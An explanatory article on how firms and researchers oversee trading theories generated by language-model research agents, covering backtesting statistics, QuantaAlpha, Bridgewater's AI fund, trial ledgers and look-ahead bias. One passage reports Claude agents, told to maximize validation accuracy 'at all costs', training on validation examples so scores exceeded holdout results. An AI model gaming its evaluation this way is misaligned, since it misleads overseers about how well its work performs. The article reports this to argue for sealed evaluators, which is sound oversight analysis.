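# Human oversight of machine-generated investment theories in systematic finance

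## What machines now do in investment research

In systematic investing, a computer applies explicit rules to data to determine what to buy and sell. A discretionary investor instead reads, talks to companies and uses her judgement to choose trades. She could not say exactly what she would have bought on a given morning in 2008, whereas a systematic investor can find out by running the written rules on old prices. In practice the two approaches overlap. Systematic firms sometimes switch their rules off in a crisis, and many discretionary managers use computers to screen for possible investments.

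Computers have applied trading rules for decades, but people devised most of them. Since about 2023, firms and academics have been building software to devise some of the rules too. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to suggest why a price should move, write the suggestion as code, test it on past data and try again. The result is a machine-generated theory, which is a claim about why and when returns are predictable, with a rule for trading on it. Human oversight is whatever people do to decide which of these theories to trade with real money.

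### How to measure a trading rule

A rule usually starts from a signal, a number that the computer calculates for each asset on each date and that is meant to predict the asset's return. One simple signal is the percentage change in a share's price over the past year. A share that rose from 100 to 120 scores 20. An investor who believes in momentum (the tendency of shares that have done well recently to keep doing well) buys the shares with the highest scores.

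A backtest simulates how the rule would have performed on past data. For each month from 2016 to 2020, say, the computer ranks the shares by the signal as it stood at the time, simulates buying the top fifty, subtracts trading costs and records the profit or loss.

Researchers usually summarize a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. If a rule earns 8% a year while government bills pay 3%, and its volatility is 10%, its Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3) / 10, or 0.5. That is respectable, since the US stock market's long-run ratio is about 0.4.

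How easily luck could explain a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 depends on how long it lasted. The t-statistic measures how far an average lies from zero in units of its own uncertainty. For returns, it is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 0.5 gives a t-statistic of 1 after four years and 2 after sixteen. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2, because luck alone produces a value at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. They may therefore need sixteen years of returns to tell a good rule from a worthless one.

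Part of a portfolio's return comes from the market's movement. Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return that known sources of risk do not explain. Suppose the market beats cash by 10% in a year and a portfolio with a beta of 0.8 beats cash by 11%. The market accounts for 8 percentage points of that, which leaves an alpha of 3%. A rule that simply holds risky shares through a rising market will backtest well even though it has no alpha.

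Design data are the past data on which someone proposes, tunes and selects theories. A holdout is data that the researcher keeps out of that search and uses to check the selected theory, for example by tuning a rule on 2016 to 2021 and then running it on 2022 to 2025. This check helps detect overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidents of the past data. A researcher might try every look-back period from 5 to 250 days and find that 37 days earned 14% a year, while 36 and 38 earned nothing. There is no obvious reason why 37 days should matter to traders, so the profit will probably disappear in the holdout.

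### Who supplies the theory

In the oldest arrangement, people supply the theory and computers apply it. Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund firm in Connecticut, built its business this way. According to *桥水的“AI改革”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the firm traces its method to a yellow legal pad from 1980 that held its first system for trading bonds. Its founder, Ray Dalio, required a written chain of cause and effect for every trade so that colleagues could criticize it. The firm replaced old rules as it learned, and over nearly fifty years it coded the result into an "expert system" that both people and machines can read. It is easy to see how oversight works in such a firm, because a person wrote each rule and colleagues can ask that person to explain it.

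Statistical prediction produces forecasts without a written reason. A machine learning model takes in dozens or hundreds of signals and fits whatever combination best predicted returns in the design data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes conventional models in finance as typically black boxes that output predictions without an explicit chain of reasoning. A reviewer can measure how good the predictions were but has no claim about the world to dispute.

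A research agent is a language model in a loop that proposes theories, has them tested and revises them based on the results. Like a human analyst, it gives a reason and a formula for each theory, but it produces theories at the volume of a statistical search. Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers, described a similar approach in 2023. According to *A.I. bull at the world's biggest hedge fund warns about using chatbots* (Taylor, 2023), he thought it "hopeless" to have a language model pick stocks directly. He planned to have language models create theories and other techniques judge them, going back and forth between the two. He said language models were bad at precision, while statistical models were precise about the past but terrible at predicting the future, so each would make up for the other's weakness.

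### One research agent, step by step

*QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind in enough detail for a reader to follow a theory through it. The agent, also called QuantaAlpha, searches for signals among the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 share index. It starts with only six daily series for each share: the opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume and the volume-weighted average price.

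The user supplies a few existing signals as seeds, and a language model uses them to draft ten research directions. It has instructions to make the directions differ, for example in whether they concern volume or price, or whether they cover a few days or several months. For each direction, the model writes a hypothesis about a market mechanism. It then translates each hypothesis into three formulas, using a fixed library of operations such as moving averages, ranks and correlations. A program turns each formula into code, and the language model repairs any code that fails to run.

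The system runs several checks before any backtest. A language model compares the hypothesis, its description, the formula and the code, and sends back whatever does not match. The system also rejects formulas longer than 250 characters or with more than six data fields, because long formulas overfit easily. It also rejects formulas that share too much structure with signals already in its collection.

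Candidates that pass go to the backtest, and the agent stores each score with every step that led to it. The agent then revises its work in two ways. In "mutation", the model reads the record of a run, picks the step that contributed most to a poor score, rewrites it and regenerates everything after it. In "crossover", it combines parts of several successful runs. The main experiment went through five rounds of this process, which took about 20 hours and used 1.8 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers needed no specialised hardware of their own.

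The agent ended with roughly 150 signals, each with a reason behind it. A standard statistical model, LightGBM, blends them into a single forecast for each share, and a simulated portfolio holds the 50 shares with the best forecasts, replacing five of them each trading day. A reviewer who approves the reason for every signal has still not reviewed the trades, because the blend that picks the shares comes with no reason of its own.

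The paper's worked example shows that a formula can match the theory behind it only loosely. In the tenth round of search, the agent combined a theory about fragile price trends driven by small speculators with one about durable trends supported by institutions. The resulting hypothesis was to follow the institutions in calm markets and bet against the speculators in turbulent ones, with market volatility setting the balance. The formula multiplies the 20-day correlation between a share's daily price changes and volume changes by its average rise from open to close over five days, then ranks the shares by the result. It does not measure whether the market is calm or turbulent. None of the six data series records who is trading either, so the "institutional" in the signal's name is an interpretation of price and volume.

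In the backtest, this signal returned 7.80% a year above the index, against 5.20% for its baseline, but its largest fall from a peak was also greater, at 11.37% against 7.30%. The language model's review flagged this weakness and the missing volatility weighting, and found the hypothesis only partly supported. It rejected the signal for direct use and recommended adding a volatility measure in the next round. This review counts in the system's favour, but each revision is also another trial on the design data.

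A second problem, which the review did not mention, is that the 7.80% appears to be a figure before trading costs, more than double what an investor would have kept. The signal's excess return was 0.0328% a day before costs and 0.0128% after them, or about 8% and 3% over some 250 trading days.

Han and colleagues designed the full system on data from 2016 to 2021 and held out 2022 to 2025 for testing. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, QuantaAlpha beat the index by 4.68% a year after costs in the holdout period. The margin was 4.53% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.12% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 2.06% with Qwen3-235B. Newer models may behave differently. The paper's abstract gives 27.75% a year for GPT-5.2, which its results table does not support. The comparison with other methods on the same shares and years is less favourable than the headline result. The information ratio in the table below is a Sharpe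 ratio with the index in place of cash.

| Method | Who supplies the theory | Yearly return above index | Information ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRA, a deep learning model | nobody | 6.81% | 1.05 | 8.51% |
| QuantaAlpha with GPT-5.2 | research agent | 4.68% | 0.65 | 11.80% |
| Alpha158(20), a public set of price and volume signals | people | 4.63% | 0.50 | 22.19% |
| RD-Agent with GPT-5.2 | research agent | 3.58% | 0.53 | 16.76% |
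| AlphaAgent with GPT-5.2 | research agent | 1.11% | 0.16 | 13.89% |

QuantaAlpha did better than the two earlier agents. It earned about the same return as an off-the-shelf set of signals, with much smaller drawdowns, but a prediction model that used no theory beat it on every reported measure.

The paper also reports very high t-statistics. For the signals that Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced, the daily correlation between forecast and next-day return averaged 0.0426 over 966 days, with a t-statistic of 7.23, which luck explains poorly. But that t-statistic is for the forecasts of all 300 shares, while an investor receives the return on a portfolio of 50 of them after costs. That portfolio had an information ratio of 0.56 over a little less than four years, equivalent to a t-statistic of about 1.1. The agent probably found a real pattern in the prices, but it remains unclear whether anyone could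 have made money from it.

### Bridgewater's artificial investor

Few firms publish as much about their methods as academics do. Bridgewater has published more than most about its aims. On its page *AIA Labs*, the firm presents the lab of that name as an effort to build an "artificial investor" that matches or exceeds expert people across everything investors do. It sets this against its own past: in the expert system computers applied causal understanding that people had generated, and the lab wants the machine to do the research that generates it. An earlier version of the firm's legal notice, *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, puts the change most plainly. There Bridgewater states that its artificial investment associate, AIA, uses AI tools to generate the investment logic that the lab's macro fund implements. (A macro fund bets on economies, through bonds, currencies, commodities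 and share indices.)

In 2024 Bridgewater said it combines models for tabular data, reasoning tools and language models into a "reasoning engine" for fundamental research. The firm also argues that systems that can generate their own explanations work better. In its account of the lab, it does not report how many theories were tried or rejected, so outsiders cannot judge the search as they can judge QuantaAlpha's from its paper.

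More is public about a narrower tool, PAT, the "pocket analyst", which Bridgewater says lets its investors complete hours of exploratory research in minutes. An investor might ask whether a conflict in the Middle East will repeat past oil shocks. According to 华尔街见闻, one agent discusses the question with the investor and draws up a plan, and a separate agent, which never talks to the user, turns the plan into code that has to pass checks. Several hundred of the firm's investors use PAT every day. It helps them investigate questions they have chosen, which is very different from letting software choose the theory.

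When the fund opened to clients in July 2024, Jensen told Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, that staff would help with risk management, acquiring data and executing trades. A September 2026 article on the German site finanzen.net, *KI schlägt Menschen beim Investieren*, reports that he has since described two set-ups, one in which AI supports human portfolio managers and one in which AI leads the investment decision and people keep control. He thought AI was still a few years from being clearly better than all of Bridgewater's people together. He runs the project and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about his forecast.

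Basak reported that the fund started with almost $2 billion, after a trial that began in late 2023 with about $100 million from the firm's flagship fund, Pure Alpha. By 1 October 2026 it managed over $4.5 billion, Reuters reported in *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. It had gained 16.4% in the year to 29 September and 13.2% a year since late 2023. Over the first nine months of 2026, Pure Alpha gained 18.4% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 11.5%. The gap between the two funds was wider in 2025, when the AI fund gained 11% and Pure Alpha 34%, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. All the fund returns come from unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

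These returns don't yet provide much evidence about machine-generated theories. The reports give no volatility for the AI fund, so readers can't compute its Sharpe ratio. Without that, the comparison with Pure Alpha means little, because a fund that takes twice the risk should have bigger gains in good years. The record is also short, so a single good quarter added almost two points to the annualised return since launch, which stood at 11.3% at the end of June 2026, according to CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*. Since the record starts in late 2023, it seems to include the months when only the $100 million trial was running. The returns show that a fund of this sort can run for nearly three years and make money, but not how much of the result came from the quality of its theories, from luck or from the people who manage its risk.

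Bridgewater's legal disclosures are more cautious about AI than its researchers are. In the risk disclosure on the AIA Labs page, the firm states that the output of AI tools will inevitably contain some error, possibly material, and that people may discover some defects, "if at all, only after an AI Tool has been used". Such notices are meant to protect the firm and tend to list every conceivable danger, so this one is not evidence that anything has gone wrong, but it describes the problem accurately. A false theory about markets is harder to notice than a coding error, which usually makes the program crash or print nonsense. Code based on a false theory runs normally and loses money slowly, and for months or years the losses look like an ordinary bad patch.

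### How common this is

Bridgewater is unusual. For *AI in Active Fund Management*, Morningstar searched the notes its 130 analysts wrote between 2019 and 2026 on roughly 3,200 rated investment strategies a year. It found meaningful use of AI concentrated in fewer than 20 firms, most of them long-established quantitative houses. In a companion article, *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI*, Morningstar names BlackRock, AQR and Goldman Sachs among these firms. It also cites a 2025 count by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which found that only about 145 of 44,000 European retail funds formally disclosed any use of AI. Yet nearly all of the 300-odd firms Morningstar reviews claim to use it in some form. The gap is partly due to "AI washing", in which a firm sells basic automation as AI, and partly due to the lack of a clear regulatory definition of what counts.

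The figure of 20 covers machine learning of every kind, much of it older than language models, so software presumably proposes the theories at fewer firms than that. But Morningstar mostly rates funds that the public can buy, so its search largely misses hedge funds and private trading firms, which have the most reason to build research agents and keep quiet about them. Man Group, a London hedge fund firm with an agent called AlphaGPT, is one of the few to have spoken openly. For most fund managers, however, AI means faster reading and summarising, and people still make the investment decisions.

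### Cheap proposals, scarce evidence

Firms that do use research agents can produce theories faster than markets produce the data to test them. A run of QuantaAlpha takes 20 hours and costs a modest amount in computing, and a firm can double the number of theories by starting a second run alongside the first. However much a firm spends, a market produces only about 252 trading days a year, and every theory has to be tested on the same data.

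Suppose that five of every hundred proposals rest on a real pattern with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the other 95 are worthless. The firm tests each on five years of data and keeps those with a t-statistic above 2. A real pattern of that strength has an expected t-statistic of only 1.1 over five years, so fewer than one in five of the real ones will pass, or about one theory. Roughly one in 44 of the worthless ones will pass by luck, or about two theories. The reviewer therefore receives about three theories with good backtests, and can't tell from the backtests alone which two are false.

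The same arithmetic applied to human analysts, who have always quietly dropped ideas that failed. But an analyst who produced a handful of theories a year left colleagues time to argue about each one, and a weak idea often came with a weak explanation. A language model writes a fluent rationale for every formula it produces, true or false. Generating more theories also has a benefit, because a wider search can reach patterns that no analyst would have thought of. This benefit seems to have a limit. When Han and colleagues ran their agent for fifteen rounds, results were best around the eleventh or twelfth, at about 350 signals, and further rounds mostly added redundancy and deeper losses.

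A firm can gather more evidence by testing its signals in other markets. Without refitting, QuantaAlpha's signals finished the four years about 40% ahead of an index of smaller Chinese companies and 19% ahead of the S&P 500. This is useful support, but markets share crises and fashions, so a second market over the same four years provides less evidence than four new years would. Much published work does not report even basic precautions. Among the 80 trading systems they examined most closely, Xia and colleagues found reports of keeping data in time order when splitting it for 50, and of explicit trading costs for only 47.

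Suppose a research agent tests 100 theories on five years of daily data, about 1,260 trading days, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The agent sends that theory to a reviewer with a paragraph explaining why the pattern exists, a short formula, working code and an upward-sloping chart. The theory's t-statistic is 1.5 times the square root of five, or about 3.4. If this were the only theory tested, luck would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand attempts. But the agent picked it as the best of 100 theories tested on the same data, so the result needs to be corrected for that selection. The reviewer cannot tell from these materials whether the 100 theories were separate ideas or small variations on five, whether the language model's training text covered those years, or whether the agent wrote its explanation before it saw the result.

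## Fixing the rules and recording every trial

Nobody can recover those facts from the winning theory once the search is over, so a firm has to record them as it goes. Before the search, it writes down what will count as success, a practice researchers call preregistration. During the search, it keeps a trial ledger, a record of every version of every theory the agent tests on the design data, including the failures.

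Both habits are older than research agents. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) proposed a seven-part protocol for quantitative research. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the protocol's first two rules are to start from a reasonable hypothesis and to keep track of everything tried. Any hint that someone looked at the data before forming the hypothesis is a warning sign. A research agent breaks the first rule by design, because it looks at the results of one theory before proposing the next. A firm can still fix the rules of the whole search in advance and require the agent to register each theory before testing it.

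### What to fix before the search

Before the agent in the running example starts, the firm could register that it will run at most 100 trials on the 500 largest US shares, using prices and volumes from 2019 to 2023 and a charge of 0.1% per trade. A theory would pass if its Sharpe ratio after costs exceeds a stated threshold and it makes money in at least four of the five years. The firm would then test only the best passing theory, once, on data from 2024 and 2025. If the firm leaves any rule open, someone could later adjust it so that a favourite theory passes, for example by lowering the assumed trading cost.

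Each theory also needs a predicted direction, such as "Shares with rising volume will beat the rest over the next week." A claim like "Volume predicts returns" can hardly fail, because the agent can trade in whichever direction made money. If the agent may reverse a signal after seeing it lose, worthless signals with a t-statistic of −2 or lower also pass, and the proportion of worthless signals that pass by luck, before costs, doubles from one in 44 to one in 22.

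The pass mark should not depend on anything the agent can influence. If the mark rises with the spread of the agent's results, the agent can lower it by adding mediocre near-copies of earlier theories, as Gençay showed in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026).

The conditions for opening the holdout can be very specific. In *Conformal Kelly* (2026), a study of position sizing, the researchers sealed 683 trading days from January 2022 to September 2024. Before opening them, they wrote down which results would confirm their central claim and which would partly refute it, and predicted that growth would be well below its level on the design data. They ruled out reporting only the better of two set-ups, adding a comparison portfolio afterwards, and splitting the period to report only a favourable part. They also banned sanity checks on the sealed data before the official run.

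Written rules help only if nobody can change them unnoticed. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) describe a simple safeguard in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the rule's code and every setting that affects its trades. Even the smallest edit almost certainly changes the hash, so an auditor can check that the rule under review is the one someone registered. Only returns after registration count as evidence, and any change to the assets, direction, timing or costs creates a new candidate with no evidence yet.

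Benhamou and colleagues also account for the number of trials by setting a budget for false positives. The firm accepts, say, a 5% chance of ever promoting a worthless rule, and each rule receives a share of that 5% when the agent registers it. Abandoning a rule does not return its share. They tested this on 24 calendar rules, such as buying at the turn of the month, in 3,000 simulated histories where no rule had any edge. A researcher who kept checking the rules and stopped at the first result to pass the usual 5% test found a false winner in 94.5% of the histories. With the budget, there were no false winners.

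Even a strong rule can take years to pass. A rule with an alpha of 14.4% a year before costs passed in only 70% of simulated histories, and half of those passes took more than 2,327 trading days, or over nine years. A rule with an alpha of 4.8% never passed. Most firms will not wait that long, so they will have to tolerate more false winners.

### How feedback wears out the validation data

Many systems check each theory on validation data, which come from a different period than the data the agent used to tune it. This works for the first theory. But if the agent uses the result to choose the next theory, the search is adaptive, meaning that each proposal depends on earlier results. For example, an agent might try look-backs of 20 and 30 days, see that 30 did better in the validation years, and then try 28 and 32. After a few dozen steps, the validation data have become design data, because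 the agent has fitted its theory to chance patterns in those years without seeing their prices.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the holdout, then combined the 500 strongest. The result scored over 63% on the holdout but about 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had used the holdout to select attributes whose tiny correlations with the label were due to chance.

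The damage depends on how much each answer reveals. *VERSE* (2026), a study of software that improves AI agents, gives formulas for this. With a validation set of 100 tasks, telling the agent how many it passed reveals at most 6.7 bits of information per round, and telling it only whether it improved reveals one bit. A list of which tasks changed reveals up to 158 bits. A chart of daily profits is like the list, because the agent can see that a rule lost money in March 2020 and write an exception for that month.

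Even very sparse feedback leaks some information about the test data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that decisions to accept or reject a candidate reveal information. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), the researchers passed only broad categories of results from 2020 to 2025 back to their system, but they concede that those years became validation data for part of the search. *AlphaDiverse* (2026) lists QuantaAlpha among systems whose repeated feedback can lead to "test-set tuning", so QuantaAlpha's holdout results may overstate its performance.

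In ordinary machine learning, agents overfit less than this theory would suggest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents saw only a validation score after each attempt, yet their validation and holdout results stayed close on every task, even over several hundred attempts. Agents that learned only whether they had improved did just as well. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

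Cutting feedback to one bit therefore seems to be a precaution with little downside, but it protects much less in markets than in these tasks, because there are fewer data and the edge to be detected is small. For 50 attempts with one-bit feedback and 5,000 validation examples, the formula that Bertran and colleagues use gives a margin of error of 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on how many times the agent has improved. With 1,260 trading days in place of 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.7 to 9.4 points. A rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 makes money on about 54% of days, so its edge over a coin toss is about four points, which is smaller than even the lowest of these margins. The formula describes a worst case and assumes independent days, but it suggests that five years of daily data allow little feedback before validation results become unreliable.

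### What the agent may write, and who judges it

An agent that writes unrestricted code can express almost any theory, but it can also read data it should not have or write code that does not match its hypothesis. Han and colleagues found direct code generation brittle for this reason, which is why QuantaAlpha has its fixed library of operations. *CosmosAlpha* (2026) also keeps numbered versions of its lists of permitted data fields and operations, so a reviewer can tell what a formula meant on the day of the test. Restricting the fields and operations makes duplicates easier to spot, too.

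However, the agent can find only what the vocabulary can express. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026) treats this as a problem of language design, in which the language must be rich enough to capture real signals and structured enough to search. An agent limited to QuantaAlpha's six price and volume series cannot state a theory about company debt or a central bank's promises. If the language cannot express conditions, the agent cannot propose a rule that behaves differently in calm and turbulent markets. A vocabulary built from well-known signals will also tend to lead the agent back to well-known signals, which weakens the case for using one. The firm can add new terms, but it should do so between searches and count any search with the expanded vocabulary as a new search.

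The firm must also choose between a single score and several gates, each with its own minimum. A single score lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness, so one very profitable month can outweigh losses in all the others. With gates, a theory has to be profitable after costs, and in enough separate years, and on enough trades. But a real pattern also has to pass every gate, on noisy data. A pattern with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent gates passes all five only about a third of the time. In practice, gates overlap, so the loss is usually smaller.

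The program that proposes theories should have no control over the program that judges them. In *AQuA* (2026), people write the data splits, the definitions and the evaluator, and seal them before the search starts. The language model can only submit a specification for the evaluator to score. The behaviour of the Claude agents with access to validation examples is a good reason to enforce this separation in software rather than in the prompt. But separation takes more work at the start, and an error in a sealed evaluator affects every trial.

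### Zhang's Autonomous Quant Researcher

In *Hard to Fool*, Henry Zhang (2026), an engineer who previously worked at BlackRock and PIMCO, describes an open-source system that takes the restrictive option each time. In an earlier version, the language model wrote Python programs, which needed a sandbox (a sealed environment for untrusted code) and could still do things the evaluator had not anticipated. In the current version, the model fills in a short form with a hypothesis and a rationale. The hypothesis consists of a time of day, a condition on earlier price movements and one of two permitted options trades. The system rejects anything else before testing it.

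Before the first test, the system hashes the vocabulary, the evaluator, the data, the costs, the trial budget and the gates into a contract. Changing any of them starts a new campaign, Zhang's term for one complete search. The system logs invalid proposals but does not count them against the budget. It rejects duplicates, including old ideas with one number changed, and accepts at most two candidates from the same family, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 reasonably different ideas.

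The data fall into three consecutive periods, called discovery, validation and holdout. A candidate must pass every gate in discovery. The system then ranks the survivors by their weakest gate and sends at most three to validation, where the statistical test is stricter if the shortlist is longer. The automatic process stops there and cannot open the holdout. When someone decides to open it, the system first writes a permanent receipt, so the holdout counts as used even if the program then crashes.

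Every proposal, refusal, crash and result goes into a ledger where each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone deletes or edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match and the campaign stops.

### What the campaigns found

Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns, some run on earlier versions of the system, and most found nothing. None of 40 language-model theories about overnight options on the S&P 500 passed discovery. Of 232 simple rules for trading exchange-traded funds, four passed discovery and none passed validation.

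In the most instructive case, a language model proposed a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the rule sold insurance against a fall in the fund's price that day and bought cheaper insurance against a larger fall, which capped the possible loss. The width of the trade is the difference between the prices at which the two insurance contracts start to pay.

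| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Net profit per trade, as a share of width | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule passed every gate in discovery and validation. On the holdout it passed eight of nine, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. A system that accepted any rule with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have promoted it. Six months is too short to conclude much more, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so the true ratio could be zero or 2. The rule also came from the model's thirteenth run, so if the earlier twelve used the same data, that run's trial count understates the extent of the search.

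Another campaign shows how strict gates can reject a promising strategy. Zhang concludes that selling same-day insurance on the S&P 500 earns a real premium, mostly unrelated to the market's general rise. The best of five registered versions passed seven of eight conditions but missed the last by about a hundredth of a percent of the trade's width, and Zhang did not relax the condition.

According to Zhang, two results passed their registered thresholds. Shares with a high proportion of off-exchange trading tended to do worse afterwards in every calendar year from 2021 to 2026. The other result came from a campaign on shares that moved sharply for reasons specific to those shares. The registered prediction that the moves would continue failed, but on days of a market-wide crash the biggest losers tended to recover. This result reverses the registered prediction and covers only a subset of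 days, so it is better to treat it as a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

Neither result fits the form the language model now fills in, which allows only a condition on recent prices followed by an options trade. Zhang lists a language model as the proposer in only two campaigns, and neither produced a rule that survived. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that the system can reject theories, but almost none that a language model can find true ones within the system's limits.

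### What the gates missed

Several bad rules passed the validation gates, and Zhang changed the system after each. One overnight options trade passed every gate with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit was beta from the rise of the index, which the system had counted as alpha. The system now removes the market's movement from trades of this kind and tests what is left.

The four fund rules that passed discovery had a similar flaw. Some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. If a condition and its opposite both work, the condition carries no information. These rules had passed because prices rose for most of the period. Zhang now reads each condition together with its opposite.

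Other failures came from the way people ran the system. Zhang opened one holdout before measuring the trading costs the result depended on, and the rule failed. Someone had saved the frozen specification for the QQQ holdout in a temporary folder, and it had disappeared by the time it was needed. Zhang rebuilt it and checked that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places before opening the holdout. The system now stores the specification with the ledger. The only success among 138 theories about bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market, turned out to use trading volume from the same period it was predicting.

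Zhang marks the one-use holdout period as used for the candidate tested on it. If other candidates can still be tested on the same months, a person who has seen one rule fail there will bring that knowledge to the next campaign, and the holdout will become less reliable with repeated use, just as validation data do. Zhang also built the system, wrote the report on it and releases the full campaign records only on request, so someone else needs to check the results.

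### How incomplete records mislead

Few published studies keep records this thorough. Zhang's companion audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), covers 75 papers that test language models in trading. Of these, 38 deducted no trading costs, and only 17 disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it. Twenty-three papers gave a number of trials, but 13 of those counts referred to repeated runs of the same configuration. Zhang had registered five predictions for the audit and reported that three failed, including the prediction that fewer than 10% of papers would give a count.

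In *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining*, Yufeng He (2026) describes an attempt to interpret a search from partial records. The project had compared a pipeline of three language-model roles with a "swarm" of twenty specialist agents. The pipeline recorded 67 decisions to keep a formula, while two runs of the swarm recorded 20 and 11, which seemed to be evidence about which design was better.

The results of the pipeline and the swarm were not comparable. The pipeline's average Sharpe ratio of 2.23 covered every formula it kept, while the first swarm run's average of 2.43 covered only the best result from each round. The pipeline seemed to keep 67 of 234 formulas (29%) and the swarm 20 of 816 (2%), but the 234 were all successful tests, while the 816 may have included failed tests and did include repeat tests of formulas with the sign reversed. Nobody had recorded whether both designs started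 from the same collection of formulas. Some model names in the reports came from a template rather than a log of the models that ran.

A second file was more misleading. It contained 1,837 formulas that the project had presented as a validation set on later data, and none had a negative result there. Yufeng He found that this was because the program had deleted every formula with a Sharpe ratio of zero or less on the later data before saving the file. An older file still contained 368 formulas with negative results, none of which were in the catalogue.

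Yufeng He then fixed a list of 1,047 formulas and kept all of them in the results, whatever their scores. On 40 Chinese shares in 2024 and 2025, 671 formulas had a positive average correlation with later returns, 252 had a negative one, and 124 produced no usable score. The median correlation was 0.015. Trading volume alone, with no agent involved, had a correlation of 0.023. The comparison is rough because the formulas cover different dates, but it means that a positive correlation alone does not show that the agents contributed anything.

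### What a usable trial ledger contains

- The complete rule, with its predicted direction, settings and costs, and a hash and timestamp from before the test.
- The versions of the data, vocabulary and evaluator.
- The model and prompt that produced the theory, and the earlier results that the agent had seen.
- The outcome of every proposal, including refusals, crashes, reversed signals and losses.
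- The daily returns after costs of every trial, so that a reviewer can see which theories were near-copies.
- Separate counts of theories proposed, tested, failed and kept, added up across all runs on the same data.
- Every use of the validation data and the holdout, with the date, the person or program responsible and what they learned.
- A hash of the previous entry, so that deletions show.

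## Keeping knowledge of the future out of the test

If the simulated trades for 2020 in the running example used information from 2021, all 100 trials are worthless, even if the trial ledger is complete. Better statistics will not expose this flaw. Gençay planted an oracle, a signal that already contains the future, and it passes the statistical tests. Such look-ahead can come from data dated earlier than the day anyone could have read them, or from a language model trained on text about the years in the test.

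### Data that arrive too early

Amazon's first quarter of 2020 ended on 31 March. On its 30 April earnings call, the company disclosed more than $600 million of pandemic costs in that quarter. Many databases file a company's results under the last day of the quarter, so a backtest that uses such a database can sell Amazon on 1 April because of costs that investors learned about a month later. The code runs normally and the figures are correct, but they are filed under the wrong date.

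Point-in-time data solve this problem by storing each figure as it was known on each date. Amazon's results then enter the backtest on 1 May, the first trading day after the call. Government statistics need the same care, because agencies revise them for months or years. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) rebuilt 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from ALFRED, an archive that keeps successive versions of each statistic. Each snapshot holds only what agencies had published by then.

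Backtests that use news need the time each headline was published as well as the date. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and bet against it after bad news of the same kind. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at that day's 16:00 close. Matched this way, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

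The same error can make whole categories of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 combinations of event type and direction and measured the next day's return. Five combinations had a t-statistic of at least 2 with calendar dates, but none did with publication times.

Testing a theory on today's large companies creates survivorship bias, because it leaves out companies that shrank or failed, and nobody knew in advance which those would be. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. In 2026, when the list was roughly current, they returned 11.4% and the fund returned 12.1%. In the running example, "the 500 largest US shares" therefore has to mean the 500 largest on each simulated date, including companies that later went bankrupt.

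A signal can also overlap the period it predicts, as trading volume did in Zhang's Kalshi campaign. A five-day average centred on the current day has the same defect because it includes the next two days.

Wang describes a check that catches many of these errors without anyone reading the code. The tester picks a cut date, replaces every price and headline after it with random ones, and replays the run. Everything the agent saw up to the cut must stay byte-for-byte identical. For the Amazon case, a firm could set the cut at 15 April 2020 and randomize all results published later. If the signal for 1 April changes, it was using results published after the cut.

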